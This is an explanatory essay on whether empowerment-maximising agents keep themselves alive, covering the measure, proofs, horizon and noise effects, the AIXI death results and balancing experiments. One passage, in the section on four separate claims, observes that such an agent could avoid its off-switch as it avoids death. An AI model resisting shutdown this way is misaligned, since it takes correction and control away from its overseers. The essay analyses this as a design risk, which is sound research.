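# Do empowerment-maximising agents keep themselves alive? The claim, the evidence and the design of intrinsic objectives

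## What empowerment measures and what was claimed about survival

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later senses. The definition is the same whether the agent is an animal, a robot or a moving dot in a simulation. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a general way to rank situations. A situation scores high if the agent could bring about many different results, and zero if nothing it does makes any difference.

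Artificial intelligence researchers have since used empowerment as an intrinsic objective, meaning one that a program computes from how the agent can sense and affect its world. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward for each task, such as points in a game or distance to a target. Some researchers hold that an agent that maximises empowerment will avoid death even though nobody rewards it for staying alive. They reason that a dead agent has no influence, so death gets the lowest possible score, and an agent that moves towards high scores will keep away from it. How far this is true depends on how the models define "influence", "death" and "moves towards".

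### The measure

Time in these models runs in steps. At each step the agent reads its sensors and acts. The action changes the state of the world, possibly with some randomness, and the sensors then register the new state. This repeating cycle is the perception-action loop. Klyubin and colleagues treat the path from action to later sensing as a communication channel, with the action as the input and the later sensor reading as the output. The agent has influence if someone who saw only the reading could work out which action it had taken.

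If an agent must leave a cell by one of four exits, each leading to a different place, its next location reveals which of the four actions it took. Identifying one of four equally likely actions takes two yes-or-no answers, so the channel from action to location can carry 2 bits. If the cell is sealed, the agent can still push north, south, east or west, but it stays where it is, so its location reveals nothing about its action and the channel carries 0 bits. In *Empowerment — An Introduction*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the general rule that, in worlds without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

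When actions have random outcomes, counting reachable states no longer measures empowerment. Suppose the four exits are open but the floor is so slippery that the agent slides out of a random one whatever it tries. It may still end up in any of four places, but its empowerment is zero because its action doesn't affect which one. On a less slippery floor, where the agent leaves by the exit it aimed for 70 per cent of the time and by each of the others 10 per cent of the time, its empowerment is about 0.64 bits.

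In symbols, let x be the present state, A the action and X′ the state that follows. Entropy, written H, is the average uncertainty about a quantity before anyone observes it: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which comes to 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes. The mutual information I(X′; A | x) is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state. Empowerment is the largest value that this mutual information can take, which information theorists call the capacity of the channel. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, write it as

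C(x) = max over p(a) of I(X′; A | x) = max over p(a) of [ H(X′ | x) − H(X′ | A, x) ]

where p(a) is the mix of probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. For the open cell with a firm floor the bracket is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. For the very slippery floor it is 2 − 2 = 0. With natural logarithms the answer comes out in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.

The definition takes the maximum over p(a) because the mutual information between actions and resulting states depends on how often the agent uses each action. If an agent always goes north, the mutual information is zero, however many exits there are. Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent picks uniformly at random, the mutual information is under 0.06 nats, almost as if it had no choice. The maximum is about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, which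 is the correct value for two distinct options. Because empowerment measures what the agent could do, an agent can be highly empowered while sitting still.

Influence also counts only if the agent can sense it. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an open grid with a box it could push, and calculated its empowerment over five moves. When the agent could sense only its own position, its empowerment was about 5.93 bits everywhere. When it could also sense the box's position, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, although its physical abilities had not changed. The 2005 work defines empowerment over sensor readings, whereas Jung and colleagues define it over states. The two definitions agree when the sensors reveal the full state, but an agent with poor sensors can score low in a place where an outside observer would say it has plenty of control.

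### From a score to behaviour

Looking one step ahead is usually not enough, so researchers compute empowerment over a horizon of n steps. A then stands for a sequence of n actions, and X′ for the state at the end. In most of this work, the agent fixes the sequence in advance and doesn't adjust it along the way. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes the horizon as the measure's foresight, because only features of the world that the actions can reach within n steps affect the score.

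An agent's empowerment depends on how many steps ahead it looks. The maze in the first 2005 paper illustrates this with a grid of ten cells by ten in which the agent may also stand still. Over one step, a dead end scores 1 bit (stay or leave) and a cell open on all sides scores log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits. Over five steps, the scores range from 3.46 bits, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach 46. Salge and colleagues observe that with a one-step horizon, an agent in a small room whose walls are a step away would score the same as one in an open field. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead in such a maze can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100. Long horizons also quickly become impractical to compute, because five actions give 5ⁿ possible sequences over n steps, or nearly ten million for ten steps. Jung and colleagues used horizons of three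 or five steps and held each action for several ticks of the simulation so that the agent looked further ahead.

The simplest way to choose actions by empowerment, and the one behind most of the survival claims, is greedy. The agent predicts the state that would follow each available action, computes that state's empowerment, and takes the action with the highest score. If an action could lead to several states, the agent can weight their scores by their probabilities. This method requires a model of how the world responds, which the designer supplies or the agent learns. It also requires a separate score for each state, because an average over states, which the 2025 primer *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* calls *general* or context-free empowerment, cannot guide a choice between them.

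The greedy rule compares only the states one step away. Salge and colleagues caution that empowerment is "not a true value function", meaning that moving towards higher empowerment need not maximise any total accumulated over time. The rule therefore does not optimise for long survival, which can only arise as a by-product of many local choices.

These models represent death as an absorbing state, one that no action can leave. Once the agent is there, every action has the same outcome, as in the sealed cell, so its empowerment is zero.

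### Where the survival idea came from

In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, their second paper of 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv ask how animals survive when a single wrong action can kill them. The standard explanation is that natural selection has bred out fatal tendencies. They doubted that feedback through death alone could teach a species what to do in each situation its members meet, because populations are finite and often small.

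Homeostasis keeps quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within bounds, which gives an animal an immediate signal about whether things are getting better or worse. But each lineage has its own list of quantities. Klyubin and colleagues wanted an equally immediate signal that would need no such list. Their central hypothesis was that "there exist a local and universal utility function which may help individuals survive". They called it local because an animal could work it out without a long history of experience or knowledge of the whole world, and universal because one definition would serve every species while still adapting to its body and niche.

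They suggested that such a function might unify the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account, each of which gives the organism more courses of action. They also drew on the board game Othello, where players do well to prefer positions that leave them more legal moves. They summarised the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

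The claim about survival was modest. The function "may help", and no agent could die in either paper's experiments, which concerned boxes, mazes and the evolution of sensors and actuators. In a footnote about a predator, the authors suggest that a natural way to model death is to assume that all actions have the same effect once the predator has eaten the agent, so empowerment drops to zero. This is a reasonable modelling assumption rather than a finding. In 2008 the same authors proposed that universal utilities might guide survival-relevant behaviour wherever an organism has no more specific drive yet, and that evolution might later turn the useful ones into dedicated drives.

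Later summaries sometimes describe a stronger link to survival. In *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) restate the original question as whether there is a local utility function "which makes possible the survival of an organism", which is much more than helping it survive.

Discussions of self-preservation rely mostly on two later statements, which differ in scope. In 2011 Jung and colleagues wrote that empowerment gives states a natural value "for a certain class of continuous control problems", typically those where the aim is to "keep a system 'alive' indefinitely". They put "alive" in quotation marks, and it means staying within a certain goal region for as long as possible. "Death" means leaving that region, as when a pole topples. Their explanation for why a short horizon is enough in these "survival-type scenarios" is that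 the dynamics are smooth, so empowerment already increases towards the best states from some distance away. They left open which systems have this property, and acknowledged that a feature that opens up new options at one particular spot will usually not affect the score until it is within the horizon.

Salge and colleagues' 2013 statement has no such restriction. They write that, in terms of the measure, "vanishing empowerment is equivalent to the agent's death", and that maximising empowerment provides "a natural drive for death aversion". Taken literally, equivalence is too strong, because the prisoner in the sealed cell and an agent whose sensors have failed both have zero empowerment but are alive. The definition supports only the claim that death has zero empowerment if it is an absorbing state. An agent guided by empowerment would be as averse to permanent helplessness as to dying,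 since both score zero.

The 2013 remark comes from a discussion of what the chapter calls the behavioural empowerment hypothesis, that evolved organisms behave *as if* they maximised empowerment when they have no specific goal. A separate hypothesis holds that empowerment is a useful task-independent motivation for artificial agents. According to the chapter, existing work does not settle either hypothesis.

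### Four claims in one

"Empowerment-maximising agents keep themselves alive" can mean any of the following, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

1. Dead states have the lowest empowerment. This concerns the measure alone, with no agent choosing anything. Mathematics can settle it once someone has specified how the model represents death.

2. An empowerment-greedy agent avoids the deaths it can foresee. Now the horizon matters, along with the accuracy of the agent's model and whether a safer action is available. A low score for death is not enough by itself. The agent ranks the states next to it, and a state on the brink may offer a great many options.

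3. The agent survives indefinitely. For this it has to stay among viable states, those from which at least one course of action keeps it alive for ever, and a state can be full of options without being viable. Picture a swimmer whom a current has carried too far out to get back. He can still swim in any direction, and over a short horizon his empowerment is as high as it was near the shore. An agent that steers clear of every death within its horizon may drift into that position without any drop in its score.

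4. Empowerment is therefore a good objective to build into an agent. Even perfect survival would not establish this. Salge and colleagues note that an empowerment maximiser will not seek out a goal that someone else has set unless the goal happens to be a highly empowered state, so the agent may live for ever and do nothing useful. Its builder may also want to be able to switch it off. If the agent's model represents shutdown as a state that no action can leave, the score gives it the same reason to avoid the switch as to avoid the predator.

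## The mathematical argument: why dead states score zero, and when that keeps an agent alive

A short proof shows that death has the lowest possible empowerment. Suppose the agent is in a state d that no action can leave, so the next state is always d. An observer is certain of the outcome before learning the action, so H(X′ | d) = 0, and is just as certain afterwards, so H(X′ | A, d) = 0. The difference is zero for every mix of actions p(a), so the empowerment C(d), which is the maximum over all mixes, is also zero. The same holds for longer horizons, because the agent is still in d after n steps.

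No state can score below zero. The definition takes the maximum over possible mixes of actions, and one of those mixes is to always take the same action, which conveys no information and so scores zero.

Empowerment is zero whenever every action has the same outcome probabilities, as on the very slippery floor, so the proof doesn't require an absorbing state. A corpse drifting down a river passes through many states, but none of them depends on anything it does. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), a paper on how bodily vulnerability might shape an agent's motives, accordingly treats the fact that all actions from a terminal state lead to the same place as a sufficient condition for zero empowerment. The condition isn't necessary, because a living agent can also have zero empowerment over a short horizon. A patient under anaesthetic has none over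 the next ten minutes but plenty over the next day, so an agent with a ten-minute horizon would rate a routine operation the same as death.

### A three-state world with one death in it

Jung and colleagues use a small example to show how a low score for death affects the states around it. The example has three states and two actions, A and D. State 3 is death, and the agent cannot leave it. In state 2, action A keeps the agent where it is and action D moves it to state 3. In state 1, action A keeps the agent in place with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves it to state 2, while action D moves it to state 2 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2.

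The scores are effective numbers of outcomes, meaning e raised to the empowerment in nats. A score of 1 means zero empowerment, and a score of 2 means one bit. The last row gives the score state 2 would have if the agent used all its action sequences equally often, instead of the mix that maximises the information.

| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
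| State 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| State 3 (dead) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| State 2, all sequences equally likely | 2 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.14 |

The dead state scores lowest in every column, as the proof requires. Which living state scores higher depends on the number of steps. Over one step, state 2 does, because its two actions have entirely different results, whereas both actions in state 1 can lead to state 2. Over two steps, state 1 does, because the agent can now aim for three different outcomes. Two As leave it in state 1 with probability 0.81, D followed by A puts it in state 2 with probability 0.8, and two Ds certainly kill it. Beyond two steps, the score of state 1 falls back towards 2 because the agent cannot reliably stay there. After five As, the probability that it is still in state 1 is down to 0.59.

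These scores count death as an outcome. In state 2 it is one of only two outcomes, so the state's one bit of empowerment comes entirely from the choice between living and dying. Removing the lethal action would make state 2 perfectly safe and reduce its empowerment to zero.

Jung and colleagues don't run an agent in this world, but their numbers are enough to work out what an empowerment-greedy agent would do there if it weighted each possible successor state by its probability. Suppose the agent is in state 1 and has a one-step horizon. Action D leads to state 2, where empowerment is 1 bit, with probability 0.8, and to death, where it is zero, with probability 0.2, so D's expected score is 0.80 bits. Action A is completely safe. It usually leaves the agent in state 1, where empowerment is about 0.78 bits, and its expected score is just under 0.80. The agent therefore chooses D, accepting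 a one-in-five chance of immediate death for a gain of less than a thousandth of a bit. With a two-step horizon, A scores about 1.11 bits and D scores 0.80, so the agent never takes a risk. Once in state 2, the agent always chooses A with either horizon.

So a greedy agent may still risk a death one step away, even if it models that death correctly and scores it at zero. It averages the scores of an action's possible successor states, and a slightly better successor can outweigh the zero.

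In the last row of the table, the agent starts from state 2 and has 32 possible sequences of five actions, only one of which (five As) leaves it alive. If all 32 were equally likely, the effective number of outcomes would be 1.14. Maximising over the probabilities of the sequences raises it to 2. Jung and colleagues count this as a strength, because the agent has two distinct options. It is a weakness in a guide to survival, however, because state 2 gets the same score whether half of the sequences are fatal or 31 out of 32 are, and an agent whose actuators sometimes slip would have good reason to distinguish the two cases.

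### Counting the dead among the options

In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable end states, because the action leaves no uncertainty about the outcome and the agent can make all those states equally likely. Divide them into L living ones and D dead ones, and

C = log₂(L + D).

The formula counts death as one more reachable outcome, so being able to die raises the score, whereas someone interested in survival would want it to add nothing or lower the score. For example, a walled terrace with three places to stand scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Removing one wall, so that the agent can also step off the edge, raises the score to log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A greedy agent won't jump, since the state at the bottom scores zero, but it will choose the terrace with the missing wall over the fully walled one.

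The problem gets worse if the model distinguishes between ways of being dead. Suppose a car has left a cliff road and the driver can still make it land in any of eight positions. If the state description records the position, each wreck is a separate absorbing state that scores zero, but the falling car scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits, as much as a car on the road with eight places to go. If the model has only a single state called "dead", the falling car scores zero. The physical situation is the same in both cases, so the low score that is supposed to keep the agent on the road depends on whether the modeller chose to record the wreck's position.

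Positive empowerment does guarantee something, though, when there is only one dead state and the horizon is long enough. Suppose the world is deterministic, with m living states and one dead state, and the horizon n is at least m. Let x be a state with positive empowerment.

- Positive empowerment means at least two reachable end states. Only one of them can be dead, so at least one is living.
- The path to that living end state never passes through death, since nothing returns from there. Counting its start, it makes n + 1 visits to living states.
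- There are only m living states, and n + 1 is more than m, so the path visits some state twice.
- The agent can repeat the actions between those two visits for ever. Therefore x is viable.

A greedy agent with this horizon moves to a viable state whenever at least one successor state has positive empowerment, and it cannot die as long as such a successor exists at every step.

The exception is when every available state scores zero. For example, an agent might stand on a ledge with two exits, one into a small cell where it would live for ever without being able to do anything, and the other into an abyss. Both score zero, so the greedy rule does not favour either. A positive score proves that a state is viable, but a viable state may score zero. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a preprint about what makes something an agent, separates viability from empowerment for a related reason.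 It uses the set of viable states to certify that the agent can go on existing, and empowerment to measure how much difference the agent can make while it does.

### Why a short horizon gives no guarantee

The third step of the proof fails when the horizon is shorter than the number of living states, because a living path can then avoid repeating any state, and death may be unavoidable from every state on it. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018), which studies the robustness of mechanical systems, describes such states. From them, the system can avoid failing at the next step but will fail within a finite time whatever it does.

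Mathematicians call the set of all viable states the viability kernel, and the usual method of finding it shows how long a horizon has to be. The method starts with a list of every living state and, in each round, removes those from which no action leads to a state still on the list. After k rounds, the list holds the states from which the agent can survive at least k steps. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009), which applies the method to decisions about natural resources, notes that the list can only shrink, and that once it stops shrinking it is the kernel. In a world with m living states, each round removes at least one state until the list stops shrinking, so the method finds the kernel within m rounds.

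A much shorter horizon is often enough. It only has to exceed the longest time for which a doomed agent can put off its death. If no doomed state allows more than five further steps of life, a horizon of six is enough, however large the world is. Short horizons are therefore more dangerous when death comes long after the last chance to prevent it, as with slow poisons and locked doors, than when it follows quickly.

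The following example has both features. An agent stands in a hall with two exits. One leads to a room where it can reach any of eight cells at each step, but the door locks behind it and the room floods after ten steps. The other leads to a corridor with three cells, where it can walk up and down forever. One-step empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits in the room and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits in the corridor, so an agent that greedily maximises it enters the room and drowns when the room floods.

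The score stays at 3 bits for a horizon of two, five or ten steps, because the agent can still end in any of eight cells. At eleven steps, every path in the room ends in the drowned state, so the score drops straight to zero and the agent takes the corridor. If the model also records which cell the body is in, the score doesn't drop at any horizon, because the eight drowned states are also worth 3 bits.

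The example depends on the door locking. If the door stayed open, a one-step greedy agent would walk in, move among the eight cells, and leave on the last possible step, when staying would give it zero bits and leaving would still give it 1.58. A greedy agent can live safely next to danger as long as it never passes a point of no return that is further from death than its horizon reaches.

One remedy is to make the agent plan. Instead of comparing the next states, it could add up the empowerment it expects to have at every future step, multiplying the score t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The room then brings 3 bits for ten steps and the corridor 1.58 bits for ever:

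room: 3(1 − γ¹⁰) / (1 − γ)

corridor: 1.58 / (1 − γ)

The planning agent chooses the corridor if γ¹⁰ exceeds 1 − 1.58/3, or about 0.47, which requires a discount factor γ above roughly 0.93. At γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are 19.5 bits for the room and 15.8 for the corridor, so the agent stays in the room and drowns as the greedy one did, even though it foresees the flood. At γ = 0.95, the totals are 24.1 and 31.7, so it chooses the corridor and survives. If the flood came after 100 steps, the agent would need a discount factor above about 0.9925 to survive.

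Even a very patient agent may not choose survival. If the corridor is shrunk to a single cell, the agent's empowerment there is zero bits at every step, so the total is zero for any discount factor. The agent would therefore prefer ten steps with positive empowerment followed by drowning to staying safely in the cell forever. An agent that maximises its summed empowerment values a longer life only to the extent that the additional steps add influence.

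*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* notes that maximising short-term empowerment and maximising long-term empowerment will generally lead to different actions, and suggests treating persistence as a problem of maximising empowerment on several timescales at once. That would help in the flooding room if one of the timescales were longer than ten steps, but the designer would still need to know how long the longest one must be.

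The horizon that the guarantee requires can be so long that nearly all living states get the same score, as in the maze with a 100-step horizon. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". At that horizon, empowerment separates living states from doomed ones but does little else. Anyone who can list all the states of a world and follow every path that far can also find the viable states by the trimming procedure described above, without calculating empowerment. The practical case for empowerment therefore depends on worlds where a short horizon is enough.

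### When the world is noisy

In every example since the three-state world, each action has had a single result. When an action can have several possible results, there may be no viable states. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, defines the viability kernel for noisy systems as the states from which an agent can avoid failure at all times with probability 1. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* requires an action whose every possible result stays within the kernel. If each step carries even a one-in-a-million unavoidable risk of failure, no state meets either condition.

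If an agent's chance of dying at each step is at least h whatever it does, its chance of surviving t steps is at most (1 − h)ᵗ, which goes to zero as t grows. With h at one in a thousand, the agent has at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. An agent can live forever only if the hazard keeps falling towards zero. If the risks at successive steps were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent would have an even chance of never dying. For any system whose risk has a fixed lower limit, "keeps itself alive indefinitely" can mean only that the limit is low and the agent keeps its risk close to it.

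An empowerment maximiser can accept a high risk of death. Suppose an agent can choose among k distinguishable results, but has a chance h of dying whichever it chooses. An observer learns the choice exactly if the agent lives, and learns nothing about it if the agent dies. This is an erasure channel with capacity (1 − h) log₂ k, so the risk of death lowers the agent's score only by the fraction h. If a constant hazard replaced the flood in the eight-cell room, the room would remain more attractive than the safe corridor until (1 − h) × 3 fell below 1.58. A one-step greedy agent would therefore choose the room even with a 47 per cent chance of dying at every step.

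A longer horizon makes the agent more careful. Over n steps the discount becomes (1 − h)ⁿ, so the agent tolerates a risk of about 6 per cent per step with a ten-step horizon and about 0.6 per cent with a hundred-step horizon. The tolerated risk is roughly inversely proportional to the horizon. It also depends on the alternatives. If the safe corridor had seven cells instead of three, the one-step agent would refuse any risk above about 6 per cent. The agent is therefore averse to death, but the strength of that aversion depends on a trade-off between survival and options that nobody chose.

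These figures assume that all actions are equally dangerous. If some are more dangerous than others, death carries information about what the agent did, as in state 2 of the three-state world, and the possibility of dying can raise the score.

Noise also weakens the case for lengthening the horizon, because nearly all calculations of empowerment use action sequences fixed in advance. Suppose a tightrope walker feels a gust from one side or the other at every step and must lean into it. A walker who reacts to each gust can stay up for ever, but one who must commit to ten leans in advance knows only the first gust and has to guess the other nine, which gives a 1 in 512 chance of survival. The ten-step empowerment of this viable state is therefore close to zero, however many places the walker could go, and it gets closer as the horizon lengthens. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* points out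 that viability allows the agent to choose each action based on its current state, whereas the usual form of empowerment does not. Salge and colleagues expected that allowing feedback would make little difference in most scenarios, though they cite an example by Capdepuy in which it raised empowerment. The difference looks as though it could be large when an agent has to react to noise to stay alive.

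### What the floor at zero does

Empowerment cannot be negative, and an agent that adds it up gains nothing more after death, so no outcome is worse than death. Where zero lies on the scale matters a lot, as a theoretical result about agents that maximise ordinary rewards shows. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it serves as a mathematical model of a general learner.

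AIXI's predictions are semimeasures, probabilities that may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die, meaning that it receives no further observations and takes no further actions. If the probabilities of everything it might observe next add up to 0.95, it gives itself a 5 per cent chance of dying. They prove that every course of action then has the same value as in a world where the probabilities add up to 1 and there is an explicit, inescapable death state that gives zero reward. Death has a value of zero without anyone assigning it one, because the agent's sum of rewards stops when it dies.

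Two theorems follow for the version of the agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, it won't take an action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that some other action has a nonzero value. If rewards are always negative, it takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. Subtracting a constant from all rewards can turn the first agent into the second. Suppose a safe life gives a reward of 0.3 per step. Subtracting 1 changes that to −0.7, while death still gives 0, so dying becomes the agent's best option. In standard reinforcement learning such a shift makes no difference, because death, if the model includes it, is a state like any other and its reward shifts too. Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of the rewards determines how strong the agent's drive to preserve itself is, and tentatively suggest that designers might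 use that range as a safety control.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that sums its empowerment. Suppose a designer subtracts 2 bits per step for energy and ends the sum at death. The corridor with three cells now contributes −0.42 bits per step, so an agent living there would score higher by dying at once. If the designer continues the sum after death and subtracts 2 bits from those steps as well, all the original preferences return. The agent's influence over the world and the definition of empowerment are the same in both versions, so whether the agent seeks or avoids death depends only on how the sum treats the steps after death. A greedy agent does not have this problem, because it compares states one at a time, and subtracting the same constant from every state, including the dead one, does not change their order.

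The self-preservation theorem is also narrower than its name suggests. It covers only deaths that are both certain and immediate, so it does not rule out an action that kills with probability 0.99 or one that kills next week. It also requires a non-zero alternative, which excludes cases like the ledge, where the options tie at zero. Martin and colleagues add that it would be naive to expect every agent to behave like their idealised ones.

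Their results about learning apply more directly to empowerment, because an agent that computes empowerment needs a model of its world and often has to learn it. Suppose an agent gives equal odds to a safe world and one that kills it with probability 0.1 at every step. After surviving 20 steps, it will be about 89 per cent confident that the world is safe, whichever world it is in. Only its own death could be evidence for the dangerous world, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove the general version: as long as AIXI survives, the probability it assigns to the true, risky environment never rises relative to the probability it assigns to a safe counterpart, and falls relative to it whenever AIXI survives a risk. In the long run, its estimate of the chance of dying on its present path goes to zero, regardless of the real danger.

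This applies only to risks that the agent runs. If it never walks off the cliff, its experience cannot contradict a prior belief that the cliff is deadly, so it may keep that belief indefinitely. An empowerment maximiser that starts without the belief has no zero-scoring state in its model to avoid, and its way of exploring may make things worse. The learning agent that Jung and colleagues built raises the score of any successor state it cannot yet predict, up to the highest possible empowerment, to encourage exploration. This rule suits a pendulum task, in which no mistake is fatal, but in a world where the agent can die it would assign a near-maximum score to a fatal state that the agent had never visited and could not predict.

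## Balancing experiments: pendulum, bicycle and acrobot

A short horizon can be enough when a system fails soon after it can no longer recover. Poles, bicycles and standing robots fail this way, because they soon hit the ground once they lean too far. Balancing tasks have become a common test of empowerment as a controller, and Jung and colleagues base their claim about keeping a system "alive" on experiments with three simulated machines.

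### Computing the score

Counting reachable states doesn't work for a pendulum, because its angle and speed vary continuously. In a simulation without randomness, two different torques almost always leave the pendulum in slightly different positions, so every sequence of actions has its own outcome and every state gets the maximum score. Jung and colleagues blurred each predicted outcome with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, so that two sequences count as different only to the extent that their blurred outcomes don't overlap. They interpret the blur as the limited precision of a real machine's motors or sensors.

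To score a state, their program lists every sequence of n actions, predicts where each one leads, and searches for the mix of sequences that carries the most information. The search method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which starts by giving all sequences the same probability. In each round it measures how much the outcomes of a sequence a stand out from the outcomes of the current mix:

d(a) = average over x′ of ln [ p(x′ | x, a) / Σ p(x′ | x, b) p(b) ]

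The average runs over the outcomes x′ that sequence a can produce, and the sum runs over all sequences b. The program then multiplies p(a) by e raised to the power d(a) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This shifts probability from sequences that duplicate each other to sequences with distinctive outcomes. In state 2 of the three-state world, where only one of the 32 five-step sequences leaves the agent alive, a single round raises the probability of that sequence from 1/32 to 1/2, which already gives the best mix. For the machines, the program repeats the rounds until the estimate changes by less than 0.00001, up to a limit of 150 rounds.

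For continuous states, the average in the formula is an integral that is hard to solve exactly. Jung and colleagues estimated it by Monte Carlo sampling, averaging over 200 random outcomes for each sequence. Each outcome has to be compared with every sequence, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of sequences. Scoring one state takes about 3 million comparisons with 125 sequences and about 12 million with 243. With five actions and a ten-step horizon, scoring one state would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ comparisons.

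| | Pendulum | Bicycle | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Torque of −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 or 5 newton-metres (Nm) | Shift the centre of mass 2 cm to either side, apply 2 Nm to the handlebar in either direction, or do nothing | Hip torque of −1 or +1 Nm, or a ready-made balancing action |
| Sequences | 5³ = 125 | 5³ = 125 | 3⁵ = 243 |
| Variance of added noise | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| State that no action can leave | None | Lean of more than 12 degrees | None |

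The pendulum torques come from the paper's appendix, because the main text misprints them. In all three tasks the agent followed the greedy rule.

### What the three machines did

The pendulum is a one-metre pole with a one-kilogram mass and a motor at its pivot. Holding the pole horizontal would take 9.81 Nm, about twice what the motor can supply, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up energy and then catch it at the top. Starting from the hanging position, the greedy agent did this and kept the pole upright for the rest of a 20-second run. Its horizon was three steps of 0.2 seconds, much shorter than the whole manoeuvre.

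Jung and colleagues compared this run with an optimal solution. They penalised every step spent away from the upright position and used dynamic programming to minimise the total penalty. This method finds the best action in every state by passing information about the goal back through the whole state space. The two trajectories were nearly the same, although the empowerment agent had no goal and looked only 0.6 seconds ahead.

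The simulated bicycle moves at a constant 10 kilometres per hour and falls unless the rider keeps correcting it. Jung and colleagues started it at leans of up to 10 degrees to either side, tipping at up to 30 degrees per second in either direction. The agent kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of these starts. Many of the failures were physically unavoidable, for example when the bicycle started out leaning far to the left and tipping further left.

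One failure was avoidable. When the bicycle started upright but tipping at 20 degrees per second, the agent recovered in one direction but not in the other, although the machine is symmetrical. Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with more samples and the agent recovered from both starts, so the cause was sampling error. Both starts lay close to the boundary beyond which no rider could recover, where a small error in the estimated score was enough to make the agent fall.

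The acrobot resembles a gymnast on a high bar. It has two links, and its only motor is at the joint between them, the "hips", so it can't directly control the angle at the bar. The greedy agent swung it up from hanging into a handstand and held it there. Empowerment dipped at times on the way up, but rose overall and peaked in the handstand.

### How far these runs bear on survival

The pendulum cannot die, because the agent can recover from any fall by swinging the pole up again, as it did at the start of the run. A hanging pole has lower empowerment than a standing one, but not zero, because the motor can still move it. The experiment shows that an agent acting to increase its empowerment reaches the upright position an engineer would have chosen, but it does not test whether the agent avoids irreversible states.

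The bicycle does test this, since the simulation freezes it once it leans more than 12 degrees. Every action then has the same result, so its empowerment is zero. This is the only one of the three tasks in which an empowerment-greedy agent had to avoid a permanent failure, and it did so over most of the range where Jung and colleagues consider avoidance possible. However, they ran no other controller on the bicycle and did not report what share of the failures was unavoidable. A controller trained only to avoid falling would have been a useful comparison.

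The simulation freezes the bicycle in whatever position it fell, instead of moving it to one common dead state, and this could also have misled the agent. A bicycle that is certain to fall could still get a positive score if its actions affect the position it ends up in, as with the car going over the cliff. The results show no sign that this happened, probably because a bicycle that is certain to fall does so too soon to have much choice of final position. The quick fall also explains why three actions of foresight were enough. Neither explanation would apply to a slow poison, because both depend on failure coming quickly.

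In the acrobot task, Jung and colleagues supplied part of the solution. Torques of −1 and +1 Nm are enough to swing the acrobot up but too crude to hold a handstand, so the researchers added a third action that calculates a suitable torque from the current state. They derived it by applying a standard engineering method, the linear-quadratic regulator, to the equations of motion around the handstand. The action works only close to that position, which the agent had to reach by itself. Once the agent had chosen the action, repeating it would have been enough to stay up.

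The extra balancing action may also have made the handstand more attractive to the agent. Far from the handstand, the action's output hits the torque limit, so it duplicates either −1 or +1. The agent then has only 2⁵ = 32 different sequences, and its empowerment is at most 5 bits. Near the handstand all three actions differ, which gives 3⁵ = 243 sequences and a maximum of about 7.9 bits. The added noise keeps actual scores below these maximums, and Jung and colleagues did not measure how much the balancing action contributed to the handstand's score.

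The paper describes the pendulum and the acrobot as balancing "indefinitely", though for the pendulum the evidence is a 20-second run. That is a reasonable extrapolation if nothing disturbs the machine. The added noise seems to have entered only the calculation of empowerment. The paper introduces it to "smear out" otherwise deterministic transitions, and the equations of motion in the appendix contain no random term. The explanation of the bicycle's lopsided failure also suggests this, because it doesn't consider random shocks to the bicycle, which would have been an obvious alternative cause. The runs are therefore little evidence about balance in wind or on rough ground, and no finite test could establish indefinite survival in those conditions.

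The designers also chose the horizon, noise level and time step separately for each machine. With too little noise, every action sequence counts as distinct and all states score close to the maximum. With too much, the effects of the agent's actions become indistinguishable. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they had no better method than trial and error, and that they looked for the shortest horizon that achieved "the desired effect". The agent received no reward for balancing, but its designers wanted it to balance and adjusted the settings until it did.

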